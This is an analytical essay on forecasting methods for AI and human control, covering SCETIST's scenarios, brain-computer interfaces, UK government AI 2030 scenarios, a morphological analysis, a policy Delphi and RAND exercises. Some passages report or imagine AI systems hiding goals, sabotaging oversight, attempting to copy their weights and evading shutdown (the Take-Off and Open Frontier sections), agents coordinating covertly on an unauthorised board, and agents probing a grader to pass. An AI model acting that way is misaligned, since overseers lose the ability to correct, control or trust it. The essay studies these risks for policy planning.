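The team used anticipatory networks to discard sequences. *Anticipatory network models of multicriteria decision-making processes* (Skulimowski, 2014) represents each decision as a point in a network, with arrows to the later decisions it affects. An early decision can limit later options or change what later decision-makers want. If its consequences are uncertain, several arrows leave the same point. Whoever makes the early decision looks ahead along the arrows, and what they foresee influences their choice. Skulimowski calls this influence "anticipatory feedback".

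Suppose a health minister in 2015 can pay for tools that help doctors check diagnostic programs, for more capable programs, or for some of each. In 2020, hospitals decide whether a doctor must approve every diagnosis. They care about how many patients they diagnose each day and what share of the programs' errors someone catches.

| Funding in 2015 | Hospitals' decision in 2020 | Patients a day | Errors caught out of 10 |
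|---|---|---|---|
| Checking tools | Doctors approve | 60 | 9 |
| Checking tools | Program decides alone | 50 | 5 |
| Some of each | Doctors approve | 50 | 8 |
| Some of each | Program decides alone | 80 | 3 |
| Better programs | Doctors approve | 40 | 6 |
| Better programs | Program decides alone | 100 | 2 |

These are six elementary scenarios. If the minister pays for checking tools, a hospital that lets the program decide alone diagnoses fewer patients and catches fewer errors. No sensible hospital would do that, so the filter removes the sequence. After either of the other funding decisions, hospitals must trade speed against safety and could reasonably choose either, so all four of those sequences stay. Skulimowski calls the sequences that pass rational and Pareto-optimal. In this example, that means a hospital could not have done better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

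The result also depends on how far ahead the minister looks. If she insists that hospitals catch at least half of the errors whatever they later decide, she can pay only for checking tools, and only one scenario is left. If she does not think about 2020, there are five. An analyst who uses the filter is therefore guessing how far-sighted real ministers are.

The team then grouped the surviving sequences with k-means clustering, which sorts items into a chosen number of groups so that each item lies close to its group's average. With two groups, the five sequences divide into three in which doctors approve diagnoses and two in which programs decide alone. Adding a third group splits those last two sequences apart, although the analyst has learned nothing new about hospitals. SCETIST used three groups in every field so that it could present all the fields in the same way, so the number of scenarios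 for autonomous systems was a choice of format and not a finding by the experts. Skulimowski explains that the team called one scenario optimistic, one pessimistic, and the other "main", "most probable" or "neutral".

### One query through a global expert system

The optimistic scenario relies on global expert systems, in which connected people, databases, sensors and programs answer a query together as soon as a user asks it.

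Suppose a haulage company wants to know whether a 60-tonne lorry can cross an old bridge on Tuesday. It queries the road agency's database, which holds the bridge's original limit of 70 tonnes but nothing about its present condition. Because the database can answer only in part, it writes a new query about what has weakened the bridge since it opened and sends it to a strain sensor on the bridge and an archive of inspections. The sensor responds at once. The archive contains an old report of corrosion that does not give its extent, so it sends a query to an inspector who visited the bridge last month. She replies that one girder has lost a tenth of its thickness.

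The answers then travel back along the same route. The archive combines the inspector's reply with the old report and returns the result to the database, which adds the sensor reading and sends the company the new limit of 55 tonnes. The automated sources that took part then switch off, and the inspector goes back to her other work. Skulimowski treats choosing the order in which to query the sources as an optimisation problem. The system should gather as much information as possible while saving time, effort and the user's money, and avoid querying the same source twice. These aims conflict, since an inspector's time costs far more than a sensor reading.

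The company sees only "55 tonnes". To check this figure, it would need to know which sources contributed and what information each provided. A harder question might involve thousands of sources. Skulimowski expects users to struggle to understand how a search worked, and notes that they may reject a useful answer because nobody can explain where it came from.

His design also requires each answer to reach a specified level of trust. Every source has a trust coefficient between 0 and 1, and a combined answer can earn more trust than any single source. Suppose the coefficient is the probability that a source is right about a yes-or-no question, and that both answers were equally likely beforehand. If two independent sources with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.7 both say yes, the probability that they are right is

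(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.90.

If one source copied the other, their agreement adds no evidence that the claim is true. A global expert system that could not detect copying would be most overconfident about the claims that other sites repeat most often.

### Three futures to 2030

In the optimistic scenario, brain–computer interfaces connect people to global expert systems and let them fully explore all available data streams and stores of knowledge. The expert systems process this knowledge further, so that people who decide rationally do no worse than autonomous systems. Matching the performance of autonomous systems doesn't by itself give people control over them, but in a later version by Skulimowski, supervisors also use the interfaces to control these systems directly.

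In the pessimistic scenario, the technologies behind autonomous systems develop faster than interfaces and global expert systems, and the autonomous systems come to dominate. As problems become more complex and data accumulate, people hand over a growing share of creative work to machines, especially in research. Eventually the machines set the goals, constraints and criteria for success, and decide where a solution applies, while human researchers assist them. People lose much more control in this scenario than when a bank's staff cannot follow a trading program, because the bank's directors still choose what the program is for.

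In the neutral scenario, various setbacks slow technology down in general and postpone the problem until after 2030. SCETIST ranked this scenario least probable.

Skulimowski writes that the survey supports the optimistic scenario, but the five questions he published with that claim provide little evidence for it. None of them concerns brain–computer interfaces or control. The panel's mean forecast for 2030 was that an advanced expert system could process about 27 percent of the information on the web, and that about 38 percent of the quantitative information online would be verified knowledge. People connected to such a system could explore a great deal of information, but far from all of it.

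### Research funding as the lever

According to Skulimowski, whether the optimistic or the pessimistic scenario occurs depends mainly on whether future interfaces can connect people directly to global expert systems and support their creative work. A government that cannot stop either these interfaces or dominant autonomous systems might still change which arrives first. Suppose that, at present budgets, good interfaces are 12 years away and dominant autonomous systems are 8 years away, and that progress is proportional to spending. Raising the interface budget by half would make both arrive in 8 years, while cutting the budget for autonomous systems by a third would make both arrive in 12.

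No single government controls either budget, though. Neuralink, the American brain-implant company co-founded by Elon Musk, raised $650 million in 2025. That year Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together invested several hundred billion dollars, mostly in data centres and other infrastructure for AI and cloud computing. A Polish research ministry could fund a useful laboratory, but it could hardly close the gap between these sums.

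In the project's recommendations, Skulimowski advises the state to prioritize research on computer security, where he expects spending to grow faster than in information technology as a whole. He also recommends more support for brain–computer interfaces, because companies that make rehabilitation devices and games want them. He lists autonomous decision systems among the opportunities for Polish firms, along with mining robots, rehabilitation robots and machine vision. He expects that combining autonomous decision-making with brain–computer interfaces could decide which robotics companies are competitive in 2025.

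This is reasonable industrial policy, but it supports both interfaces and autonomous systems. If the government spent 20 percent more on each, the autonomous systems would still arrive first. One of the project's less prominent proposals, Skulimowski's "electronic preference record", seems more useful for control. It would let software select information and offers according to what the user wants instead of what the seller's system is designed to promote. This would protect people's ability to act on their own goals without requiring them to keep up with the technology.

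The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a more general version of the argument about timing in *Existential Risks* (2002). His principle of "differential technological development" is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten human survival, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences to be in place before many independent powers had offensive weapons. The principle is meant for cases where people will probably develop both kinds of technology sooner or later, so a ban would fail but changing the order in which they arrive might work.

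Bostrom's principle includes holding back the dangerous technology, which SCETIST did not recommend. Bostrom also judges research by its effect on risk, whereas much of SCETIST's advice concerned markets. The two approaches share a weakness, however, because one technology can be both the danger and the protection. SCETIST expected autonomous web crawlers to drive global expert systems, and Skulimowski gives a crawler carrying out a complex search as an example of autonomous systems taking over intellectual work. Funding better crawlers would therefore speed up both the tools that let people keep pace with autonomous systems and the autonomous systems themselves.

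### Does a faster connection give control?

The optimistic scenario would be worth its drawbacks only if people lose control because information moves too slowly between them and their machines. The speed of commands leaving the brain does not seem to be the bottleneck. Researchers measure this speed in bits per second, and choosing one of 256 equally likely options conveys 8 bits. In 2015, Xiaogang Chen and colleagues reported speeds of up to 5.3 bits a second using scalp electrodes to detect which of several flickering characters a person was looking at. In 2024, Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive Neuralink's implant, controlled a cursor at 8 bits a second. The company's engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. The implant is a great gain for Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the shoulders down, but a supervisor with working hands would have been slightly slower with it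 than with a mouse.

Supervisors rarely need even that speed. A person can stop a program with one bit of input, and someone who could choose among 256 responses every second would still have to work out which one was right.

Getting information into the brain is a harder engineering problem. Skulimowski cites two experiments on direct communication between brains. In 2014, Carles Grau and colleagues sent the words "hola" and "ciao" from a person in India to people in France, whose brains were stimulated with magnetic pulses so that they saw the message as flashes of light. The system carried roughly two bits a minute. In 2019, Linxing Jiang and colleagues connected people in groups of three to play a game like Tetris, with two players telling the third whether to rotate a block. The groups were right about 81 percent of the time, but each message was a single yes or no.

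Even enormous improvements in these devices might not help much, because the eyes already send data to the brain quickly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom notes that the retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and that the brain has a large amount of specialised tissue to interpret them. He argues that sending more data would do little to speed up thinking or learning unless the brain also became better at interpreting it. He also thinks people could get most of the benefits from devices outside the body, without surgery.

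Agents can produce more text than people can follow. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. If each wrote 40 words a second, together they would produce 48,000 words a second. A person reads about 4 words a second, so following everything would take 12,000 people. An interface that let people read ten times as fast, with full understanding, would still require 1,200 people, or one for every agent, which would defeat the purpose of having agents.

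Even if reviewers could read instantly, they would still need time to think. Suppose an insurance reviewer spends one minute reading each claim and four minutes judging it. An interface that eliminated the reading would let him review 125 claims a day instead of 100. Two such reviewers could then check 2.5 percent of the program's 10,000 daily decisions, up from 2 percent.

It is also doubtful that more information improves the judgement. In a 1965 experiment, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including clinical psychologists, a patient's history in four instalments and asked the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him after each. Their accuracy barely changed, from 26 to 28 percent (guessing would have produced 20 percent), but their average confidence rose from 33 to 53 percent. A short case history differs from a global expert system, and extra information helps when someone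 lacks a particular fact. But Oskamp's participants would have been safer supervisors with less to read, because they would have had a better sense of how little they understood.

### What an interface might still do

A defender of the optimistic scenario could answer that the global expert system would read and combine the evidence, so nobody would have to put raw data into a supervisor's head. The interface would let the supervisor question the system as easily as she consults her own memory. Kennedy (2014) sets a similar goal in *Brain-machine interfaces as a challenge to the “moment of singularity”*. He sees these devices as a way to give the brain unlimited memory, calculation and communication, and argues for a hybrid human who could compete with AI. On this view, the interface would improve the capacity for judgement that Bostrom says is lacking.

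If an implant gave the insurance reviewer an intuition based on millions of earlier claims, he might recognise a bad decision as quickly as he recognises a face. Some early evidence suggests that devices can assist a mental process as well as carry signals. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, in a small group of people with epilepsy, using patterns based on each person's own brain activity. The participants' performance on memory tests improved by about 35 percent. But these tests measured memory for pictures, and understanding an insurer's whole archive would require far more.

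The defence also moves the problem of control to the global expert system. If the reviewer's new intuition comes from that system, he is trusting it to have selected and weighed the evidence properly, and he may find an intuition harder to doubt than a sentence on a screen. An error or deliberate distortion in the system would feel to him like his own opinion. Like the haulage company, he would need independent sources and a way to see where an answer came from, and he could have both without an implant.

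The expert system is the most defensible part of the scenario, provided that people have good reasons to trust it. The interface matters less than SCETIST supposed, at least until someone shows that it can improve judgement as well as access.

### The race in late 2026

Autonomous systems have developed quickly, and in Sherburn's test the best model already chose experiments more efficiently than human experts did. In the neutral scenario, setbacks slow technology down before 2030, but this has not happened so far. Companies or governments could still agree to slow AI down, but that would be a decision about control rather than the general loss of momentum described in the SCETIST scenario.

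Global expert systems have partly arrived, in a form the project did not describe. A language model with web search can split a long question into parts, search many sources and combine the results. In a team of agents, one agent can start others to find missing information, much as the road agency's database did. These systems can handle almost any kind of question, which brings them close to the universal answering system that survey respondents were asked to imagine.

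Language models mostly lack two parts of the design. They usually draw on documents that people have written, whereas in SCETIST people themselves were to be connected as sources, like the inspector at the bridge. Chatbots often link to their sources but do not normally guarantee a stated level of trust. The RAND team that used language models to write its report had to remove references to nonexistent papers, which a system with reliable trust coefficients would have flagged.

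These systems also blur the distinction between the two technologies in the race that SCETIST described. The model that answers a doctor's question can, with different instructions and permissions, run as an agent that places orders or changes a database. Global expert systems were supposed to help people keep pace with autonomous decision systems, but companies now sell both in the same product. Because better models are likely to improve both, a government that wants expert systems to pull ahead would have to fund the parts that serve only the human user, such as records of where an answer came from and independent checks on it.

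Brain–computer interfaces are far behind. Neuralink reported in January 2026 that 21 people were taking part in its trials, up from 12 the previous September. Even if that number had grown a hundredfold by December, only about 2,000 people would have the device. Its users have severe paralysis or similar conditions, and the device carries signals out of the brain but does not put knowledge in. Implants that decode attempted speech are faster than those that control a cursor. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported decoding 62 words a minute from a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. About one word in four was wrong when she could use a large vocabulary.

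Devices that send information inwards are common in one field, the treatment of hearing loss. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve and allow many deaf people to understand speech. The implants are a medical success, but they also illustrate Bostrom's argument, since a person who hears through one still takes in a lecture only as fast as the lecturer speaks.

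Autonomous systems have developed much faster than interfaces, so in that respect the condition for the pessimistic scenario holds. The scenario's outcome has not followed, or at least not completely. OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models, and people generally choose what agents work on and how to score the results. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did adopt an aim nobody had given them, to learn how the scoring worked, but they did so to reach a passing score that OpenAI had set up, which is far from deciding what research is for.

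The optimistic scenario has four years left to come true by 2030 in its original form, which is very little time even if AI speeds up the research. Surgeons would have to implant devices in healthy supervisors, regulators would have to allow it, and the devices would have to send complex knowledge into the brain, which none has yet done. Non-invasive devices, in which Skulimowski says people place the greatest hope, would avoid surgery but have generally carried less information.

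People could still find another way to achieve what the optimistic scenario promised. The volunteers who certified Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 kept control of the standard it had to meet, using only a keyboard, a few lines they could read and a checker they had reason to trust. It is not yet clear whether anyone can build comparable tools for medical, financial or military decisions before 2030, but that will probably matter more than the speed of any implant.

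## Later studies that treat control as one uncertainty among several

SCETIST's scenarios for autonomous systems depended mainly on which of two technologies would mature first. Later studies have added questions such as who owns the leading AI systems, whether rival countries cooperate, and how much authority people hand to machines. In these studies, people can lose control in several of the possible futures, for different reasons. American intelligence researchers, the British government and a Finnish think tank each ran a study of this kind. The three studies differ considerably in how they fit control into their scenarios, which affects what a reader can learn from each.

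### Fifteen million combinations

General morphological analysis is a method for problems with too many parts to fit on one chart. An analyst lists the dimensions of the problem and a few conditions for each, then builds each possible future by taking one condition from every dimension. Two dimensions with four conditions each give 16 futures, and four such dimensions give 256. The analyst then compares the conditions in pairs and discards every future that contains two conditions that cannot occur together.

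Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) applied this method to advanced AI in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. Kilian and Bailey worked at the US National Intelligence University. The study used 14 dimensions. Six concern the technology, such as how capable AI becomes, how quickly it improves and how widely it spreads. Three concern its surroundings, including the race between countries and the main way in which AI systems fail. The remaining five, grouped under control, cover whether today's safety techniques will work on much stronger systems, who builds the first advanced AI, in which region they build it, how strong international rules are, and how strict companies' own safety standards are.

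Control in this scheme therefore means the things that policy might change, and no dimension records whether people end up in control. The scheme lists the failure that people fear, in which AI systems acquire resources and influence that nobody meant them to have, separately as one condition in the technical risks dimension.

The paper gives 47 conditions and 15,116,544 combinations, which do not match. Four dimensions have four conditions each and ten have three, which makes 46 conditions and 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. The published ratings also cover 46 conditions. A 47th would have raised the number of combinations to at least 18.9 million, so the total is right and the 47 is probably a slip.

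A single judgement about consistency can remove many futures from this total. Suppose an analyst decides that a slow transition, which takes decades, is inconsistent with advanced AI arriving in under 20 years. A quarter of the combinations have the slow transition, and a third of those have the short timeline, so the decision removes a twelfth of the total, or 1,259,712 futures.

Kilian and colleagues kept 1,120 pairs of conditions but did not combine them into complete futures. The 46 conditions allow only 981 different pairs across dimensions, so the list probably includes some pairs in both orders. The larger problem is that a pair covers only two of the 14 dimensions. A complete future contains 91 pairs, and it is consistent only if all 91 can hold at once.

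Experts had rated every condition for its impact and its likelihood. Kilian and colleagues gave each pair the average of its two ratings and sorted the pairs by k-means clustering, which SCETIST had also used. They chose four groups and described each as a possible future. But this procedure groups conditions that experts rated alike, whether or not they would occur together. If experts thought a dock strike and a flood equally harmful and equally likely, the algorithm would group them together, even though neither makes the other more likely.

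The four futures still differ in useful ways. In "Balancing Act", AI improves slowly and the main danger is people who use it for cyberattacks. In "Accelerating Change", technology companies grow more powerful than governments while institutions fall behind the technology. In "Shadow Intelligent Networks", many modest systems interact and may together depart from their users' goals. In "Emergence", machine intelligence leaps suddenly during an arms race, and an AI seeks power. People could lose control in three of these futures, but only "Emergence" resembles Good's intelligence explosion.

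The sorting also made one danger look less likely than the experts judged it to be. It placed influence-seeking by AI systems in "Emergence", which the study rates as somewhat unlikely, but the experts gave influence-seeking a likelihood rating of 65, compared with 45 for a sudden leap. Someone who read only the four stories would conclude that influence-seeking matters mainly if AI improves suddenly, which the ratings don't support.

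### What the ratings measure

The study received 42 sets of ratings for impact and 79 for likelihood. According to feedback from respondents, the impact questions were harder, because they required more speculation. The respondents came from AI companies, universities, government and online forums about AI safety, and ranged from specialists to people with only a basic knowledge of the subject. Some of their average ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, were:

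| Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 88 | 45 |
| AI arms race | 86 | 67 |
| Influence-seeking by AI | 84 | 65 |
| Advanced AI in under 20 years | 78 | 42 |
| Weak international governance | 73 | 44 |
| Moderate international governance | 34 | 49 |
| Strong international governance | 15 | 43 |

A "fast takeoff" here means that AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within minutes, hours or days. The experts rated the likelihood of each condition separately, so their ratings for competing conditions did not have to add up to 100. The four possible speeds of transition received 33, 55, 55 and 45, which add up to 188. The fast takeoff's rating of 45 is therefore not a 45 percent chance. Kilian and colleagues sometimes describe the ratings as percentages, which can mislead readers on this point. The ratings can still be ranked, and they show that the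 experts found a fast takeoff less likely than a moderate one and more likely than a slow one.

Averaging two ratings makes them even less like probabilities. The probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability of the less likely one. Respondents rated AI staying about as capable as it was in 2022 at 27, and failures of AI systems being the main risk at 74. The average is 50.5, nearly twice the lower rating.

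"Impact" also seems to have meant harm or disruption, since cooperation between countries and companies received only 13 even though it could change a great deal for the better.

The ratings for international governance are the most informative about control. Respondents found weak, moderate and strong governance almost equally likely, but expected weak governance to do far more damage. Governance therefore fits the definition of a critical uncertainty very well, since it matters greatly and its course is unknown. Industry safety standards showed a similar pattern. Respondents rated a decline in standards at 79 for impact and 39 for likelihood, and the strictest standards at 12 for impact and 49 for likelihood.

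The correlations that Kilian and colleagues calculated between dimensions are much less informative. Many are above 0.9, and the one between the dominant kind of risk and the technical risk reaches 0.994. They calculated these figures after averaging the ratings of all the conditions within a dimension, which for governance removes the information that matters. An expert who gives weak governance 90 and strong governance 10 has the same average as one who gives them 10 and 90, although the two disagree completely.

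Ratings can also correlate because of how people fill in surveys. If some respondents choose high numbers for everything and others choose low ones, all the dimensions will appear related. Kilian and colleagues take the correlations as a sign that a change in one condition could affect another. That may well be true of an arms race and safety standards, for example, but only evidence about countries and companies could establish it.

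### The British scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) began with far fewer combinations. The Office, which advises British ministers, developed the scenarios during 2023, in time to inform that November's international AI Safety Summit, and published them in April 2025. The team consulted more than 70 experts and chose five critical uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative. Voting is less systematic than using a clustering algorithm, but the experts were choosing between whole futures, so somebody had at least considered whether the parts of each future fit together.

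A new set replaced these scenarios on 15 June 2026. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses six critical uncertainties:

- Capability is how far AI improves and which tasks it does better than people.
- Distribution and model access covers how many companies and countries build the best systems, and who can use them.
- Security is whether AI acts as intended and stays controllable, and how much harm people do with it.
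- Adoption is how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it.
- Labour displacement is how far AI replaces workers instead of helping them.
- Global cooperation is whether countries agree on rules for AI or fight over it.

The office scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. The ends of the scale mark plausible limits for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI much better than in mid-2026.

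| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, and organisations give AI little autonomy. Agents still surprise their operators by deleting emails or documents, but the damage is limited. In Open Frontier, AI is equally limited, but anyone can download and modify models almost as good as the best, which benefits small companies as well as criminals and hostile states.

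In Augmented Growth, AI matches an average person at most mental tasks. Laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most decisions, and dangerous incidents have led to much better safety techniques. AI is equally capable in Transformation Economy, but two American companies supply most users, and most firms automate many of the jobs that people could do remotely. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task.

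The office gives no probabilities for these futures and leaves out any action by the British government, so that departments can test their own policies against them. The lowest capability score, which describes AI that supports discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs on its own, already looks cautious in mathematics. Five months after publication, Alpöge and Claude had a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

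### Where control appears in the scores

The security score covers both human control of AI systems and criminal use of them, and one can improve while the other gets worse. If every AI system obeyed its operators perfectly but criminals used these systems to shut down a hospital every week, the office would have to choose between a high score for control and a low one for crime. A reader who sees a 2 for Open Frontier can't tell which of the two went wrong.

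In that scenario, the danger comes both from criminals and from AI systems that operators occasionally lose control of. These systems coordinate huge numbers of copies, gather resources and evade attempts to shut them down. Open Frontier scores only 1 for capability, so the office evidently thinks that AI could escape human control without an intelligence explosion, even while skilled people are still better at strategy.

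A high security score does not rule out a gradual loss of control, either. Transformation Economy scores 4 on security because its systems generally act as intended. People still approve the main strategic decisions, but they overrule AI less and less, and their influence declines. The office expects this to continue after 2030 even if the systems stay secure. This decline closely resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues described. It appears in the adoption score, where readers could take a 5 as good news.

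The Department of Health and Social Care's use of the scenarios shows how easily planners can overlook the question of control. The department adapted Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off for its own planning, and reinterpreted security as whether governance can manage risk without making Britain less competitive. A hospital planner could answer that question without asking whether a diagnostic system would follow instructions, although the choice of Take-Off at least keeps that problem in the background.

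### A system that hides its goals

In Take-Off, the leading AI system has learned during training to resist human control and seek influence. Nobody intended this, and its operators are unaware of it. It secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. According to a leaked memo, it may have tried to copy its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to an outside server. But each incident looks isolated, each repair seems to work, and the system's reasoning is too opaque for anyone to check.

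Meanwhile, the United States and China are in an arms race as tense as the Cold War. Officials dismiss the safety concerns and give the system significant control over critical systems. People formally approve the most important decisions, but they almost always accept recommendations they struggle to understand. Looking towards 2040, the office warns that such a system might disrupt infrastructure, launch cyberattacks or persuade powerful people to help it, and that in the worst case it could threaten human existence.

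AI escapes control in both Take-Off and Open Frontier, but it conceals this only in Take-Off. The rogue systems in Open Frontier cause service outages, so people know that something is wrong and need ways to find and stop it. In Take-Off, the system passes inspection. Its owners would need a reason to investigate a system that appears to work very well, when switching it off could lose them their lead over a rival.

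The security score of 1 relies on information that an official living in Take-Off would not have. That official would see rare errors, isolated incidents and successful repairs, and might reasonably give security a 4, the same as in Transformation Economy. The office advises policymakers to ask how they would know which future they were moving towards. Test results might not distinguish these two futures until something went badly wrong. Other signs would be harder for an AI system to hide, such as a sudden acceleration in AI research or a steep fall in the number of recommendations that officials reject.

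Take-Off also combines several dangers that could occur separately. It is the only scenario in which AI outperforms experts, and the only one in which the leading system conceals its goals. The office has reason to link these, since it thinks safety measures tend to lag further behind when capability improves quickly. But a department that tests a plan against all five scenarios still won't have tested it against hidden goals in AI of average human ability, or against a takeoff in which the safety techniques work. If the plan fails in Take-Off, the department can't easily tell whether the speed, the arms race or the deception caused the failure.

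Events soon suggested that at least some of these dangers can occur separately. Just over three weeks after the scenarios appeared, OpenAI's agents began coordinating on an unauthorised message board, and some disguised their actions. They were far less capable than the AI in Take-Off and far worse at hiding, since their written reasoning revealed what they were doing.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

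The nearest scenario in the first set, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", scored 4 for safety. In it, a company releases what it calls artificial general intelligence, and the system passes all the agreed checks. Evaluators still cannot tell whether it really behaves well or does so only because it has recognised that it is being tested. Some researchers fear that it could get around its guardrails and improve its own code, but neither the characters nor the reader learns whether they are right.

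The office merged this story with another from the first set, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", in which powerful open-source agents did serious damage through accidents and misuse. The merged scenario, Take-Off, has a score of 1. The office says the lower score reflects the scenario's themes more accurately, and it does make the danger clearer. But the old version was arguably better practice for officials, who in a real case would have only the test results and the doubts.

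The 2026 set also treats labour displacement as a separate uncertainty, so wide use of AI no longer implies mass unemployment. It lowers capability from 3 to 1 in the scenario about open models, formerly called "AI 'Wild West'". In 2023 that scenario was mainly about fraud, disinformation and other misuse. The new version adds the rogue systems, so the office now connects a loss of control with weaker AI than before.

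The biggest addition is Augmented Growth, a mostly favourable scenario. The first set deliberately left such futures out because its purpose was to give policymakers problems to solve, and most of the experts thought that good outcomes would require government action. In the new scenario, safety techniques improve after serious incidents, so even the office's best future for control depends on people getting a warning they can survive. The European Union and the Five Eyes countries also agree on shared standards, which is awkward because Britain belongs to the Five Eyes and the scenarios are supposed to contain no British policy. Compliance elsewhere is only partial, and the office warns that dangerous systems could still spread after 2030.

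### A survey designed to expose disagreement

An ordinary Delphi survey encourages experts to converge. In 1970, Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi, a version for policy questions, which have no single correct answer. Its organisers look for the strongest opposing views and the assumptions behind them, so they care more about having a varied panel than about reaching consensus.

In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues used this method to study the future of European AI governance. The team, from the think tank Demos Helsinki and the University of Turku, invited 203 experts in April 2024. It received 22 responses in the first round, which ended in early May, and 19 in the second, which ended in mid-June. Twelve people answered both rounds, so 29 took part in all. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and other non-profit groups.

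In the first round, the experts rated statements about the future for both likelihood and desirability. The separate ratings distinguish what people expect from what they hope for, which are easy to confuse in a forecast. The table shows how many chose one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale, out of 22 people who rated likelihood and 21 who rated desirability.

| Statement | Likely | Desirable |
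|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 18 | 0 |
| Strong global bodies or treaties will govern AI by 2030 | 6 | 18 |
| Safety concerns will lead to severe limits on larger AI models within a few years | 3 | 10 |
| European rules will hinder innovation and drive AI companies elsewhere | 4 | 1 |

Ojanen and colleagues call the mismatch a "desirability-probability gap". It was wide for global governance and for citizens' panels and similar ways of involving the public, which most experts wanted and few expected. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that belief in an AI race may be part of the cause, because governments that fear losing will rule out the options that experts like best.

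The experts also disagreed about which dangers matter most. Each could choose up to three risks to democratic societies. Twelve of the 22 chose the concentration of power in AI companies, ten chose disinformation and related threats to elections, and only five chose the safety and security of advanced systems. The experts gave broadly similar numerical ratings for the overall risk from AI, but their comments showed that some worried about near-term social harm and others about threats to human existence.

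The two groups fear losing control of different things. If a city buys its traffic system from a company that raises the price every year and refuses to explain how it works, the first group will see a loss of control even if the company has full control of the software. The second group will be more worried if nobody can control the software. Some policies would help with both problems, such as giving inspectors more money and legal powers. Others could divide the groups. A costly safety licence for large models might prevent accidents but leave the market to the few companies that could afford it.

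The experts also disagreed about whether international cooperation should focus on the safety of the most advanced AI, leaning slightly against it on average. One policymaker thought that talking only about safety was partly reductive, but that safety was the subject on which countries might be able to cooperate. This argument is useful to diplomats whichever side is right, and a survey that reported only the average would have omitted it.

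On other questions, the panel mostly agreed. About 80 percent rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation. One respondent from a think tank or non-profit group said that AI companies in Britain had promised early access for safety testing and then failed to provide it. The experts also thought that European rules would stay useful mainly if regulators had enough money and staff to enforce them, and they put less weight on wording the law to fit any technology. Their point about enforcement applies to control in general, since a rule that lets inspectors suspend a dangerous system achieves little if there are too few inspectors for the number of systems.

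Ojanen and colleagues found more agreement than they had expected, but their measure makes agreement fairly easy to find. It combines two neighbouring ratings, one of which may be neutral. On the likelihood of severe limits on larger models, nine people chose "unlikely" and nine chose "neutral". Together they make up 82 percent of the panel, so the result counts as high consensus, even though half of them expressed no view.

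The panel's composition also affected the results. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second, so the strong rejection of self-regulation is unsurprising, as Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not show the panel the full first-round results, and some people joined only for the second round. Experts therefore had little chance to answer one another's arguments, and the chance to do so is the main advantage of a policy Delphi over an ordinary survey. The study identified several disagreements but could not establish which would remain once experts had heard good counterarguments.

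### The same failure in each design

If the AI system balancing a country's electricity supply were hiding its goals, as in Take-Off, the morphological analysis would treat this as a condition with an impact rating of 84. An analyst could compare it with an arms race or weak governance, and combine it with other conditions in ways nobody had considered, but the rating would not help the grid's operators notice the problem.

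The British scenario describes how people might miss the warnings, but it gives no likelihood, so a minister can't use it to decide how to divide spending between the grid's AI and unemployment. From a policy Delphi, the minister would learn who is likely to oppose an inspection law and why. But its panel might include nobody who understands the grid, and the experts could agree on the law and still be wrong about the AI.

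In all three designs, people judge the failure from a distance and with plenty of time. RAND runs a series of tabletop exercises about artificial general intelligence, which give players a role in an imagined crisis and make them decide what to do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players act as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommend how the government should respond.

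RAND held 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios, according to staff member Rich Girven. The sessions took more than 1,400 hours of players' time. Each session lasts two hours, so a typical one must have had about 13 players.

An exercise of this kind can withhold from its players what a reader of Take-Off knows from the beginning. The players might see only that power has failed in several cities, and have to decide whether to blame a foreign government, a software fault or the AI. If they shut down the wrong system, or spend the first hour arguing about who has the authority to shut down anything, the organisers have found a weakness that a rating or a written scenario could easily miss. The organisers can't learn from the exercise how likely the crisis is, because they chose it. With four sessions of about 13 people each, they would also have to be careful about assuming that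 most governments would make the same mistake as one committee.

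## How well experts have foreseen AI and human control

Ratings, scenarios and crisis exercises all start from what someone thinks could happen, so it matters how well experts have foreseen AI. Experts make two kinds of forecasts that are easy to confuse. Capability forecasts are about what AI will be able to do by a certain date, and control forecasts are about whether people will still be able to direct it. An expert could correctly predict the year AI outperforms accountants but be wrong about whether accountants could overrule it.

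### Too slow on capabilities

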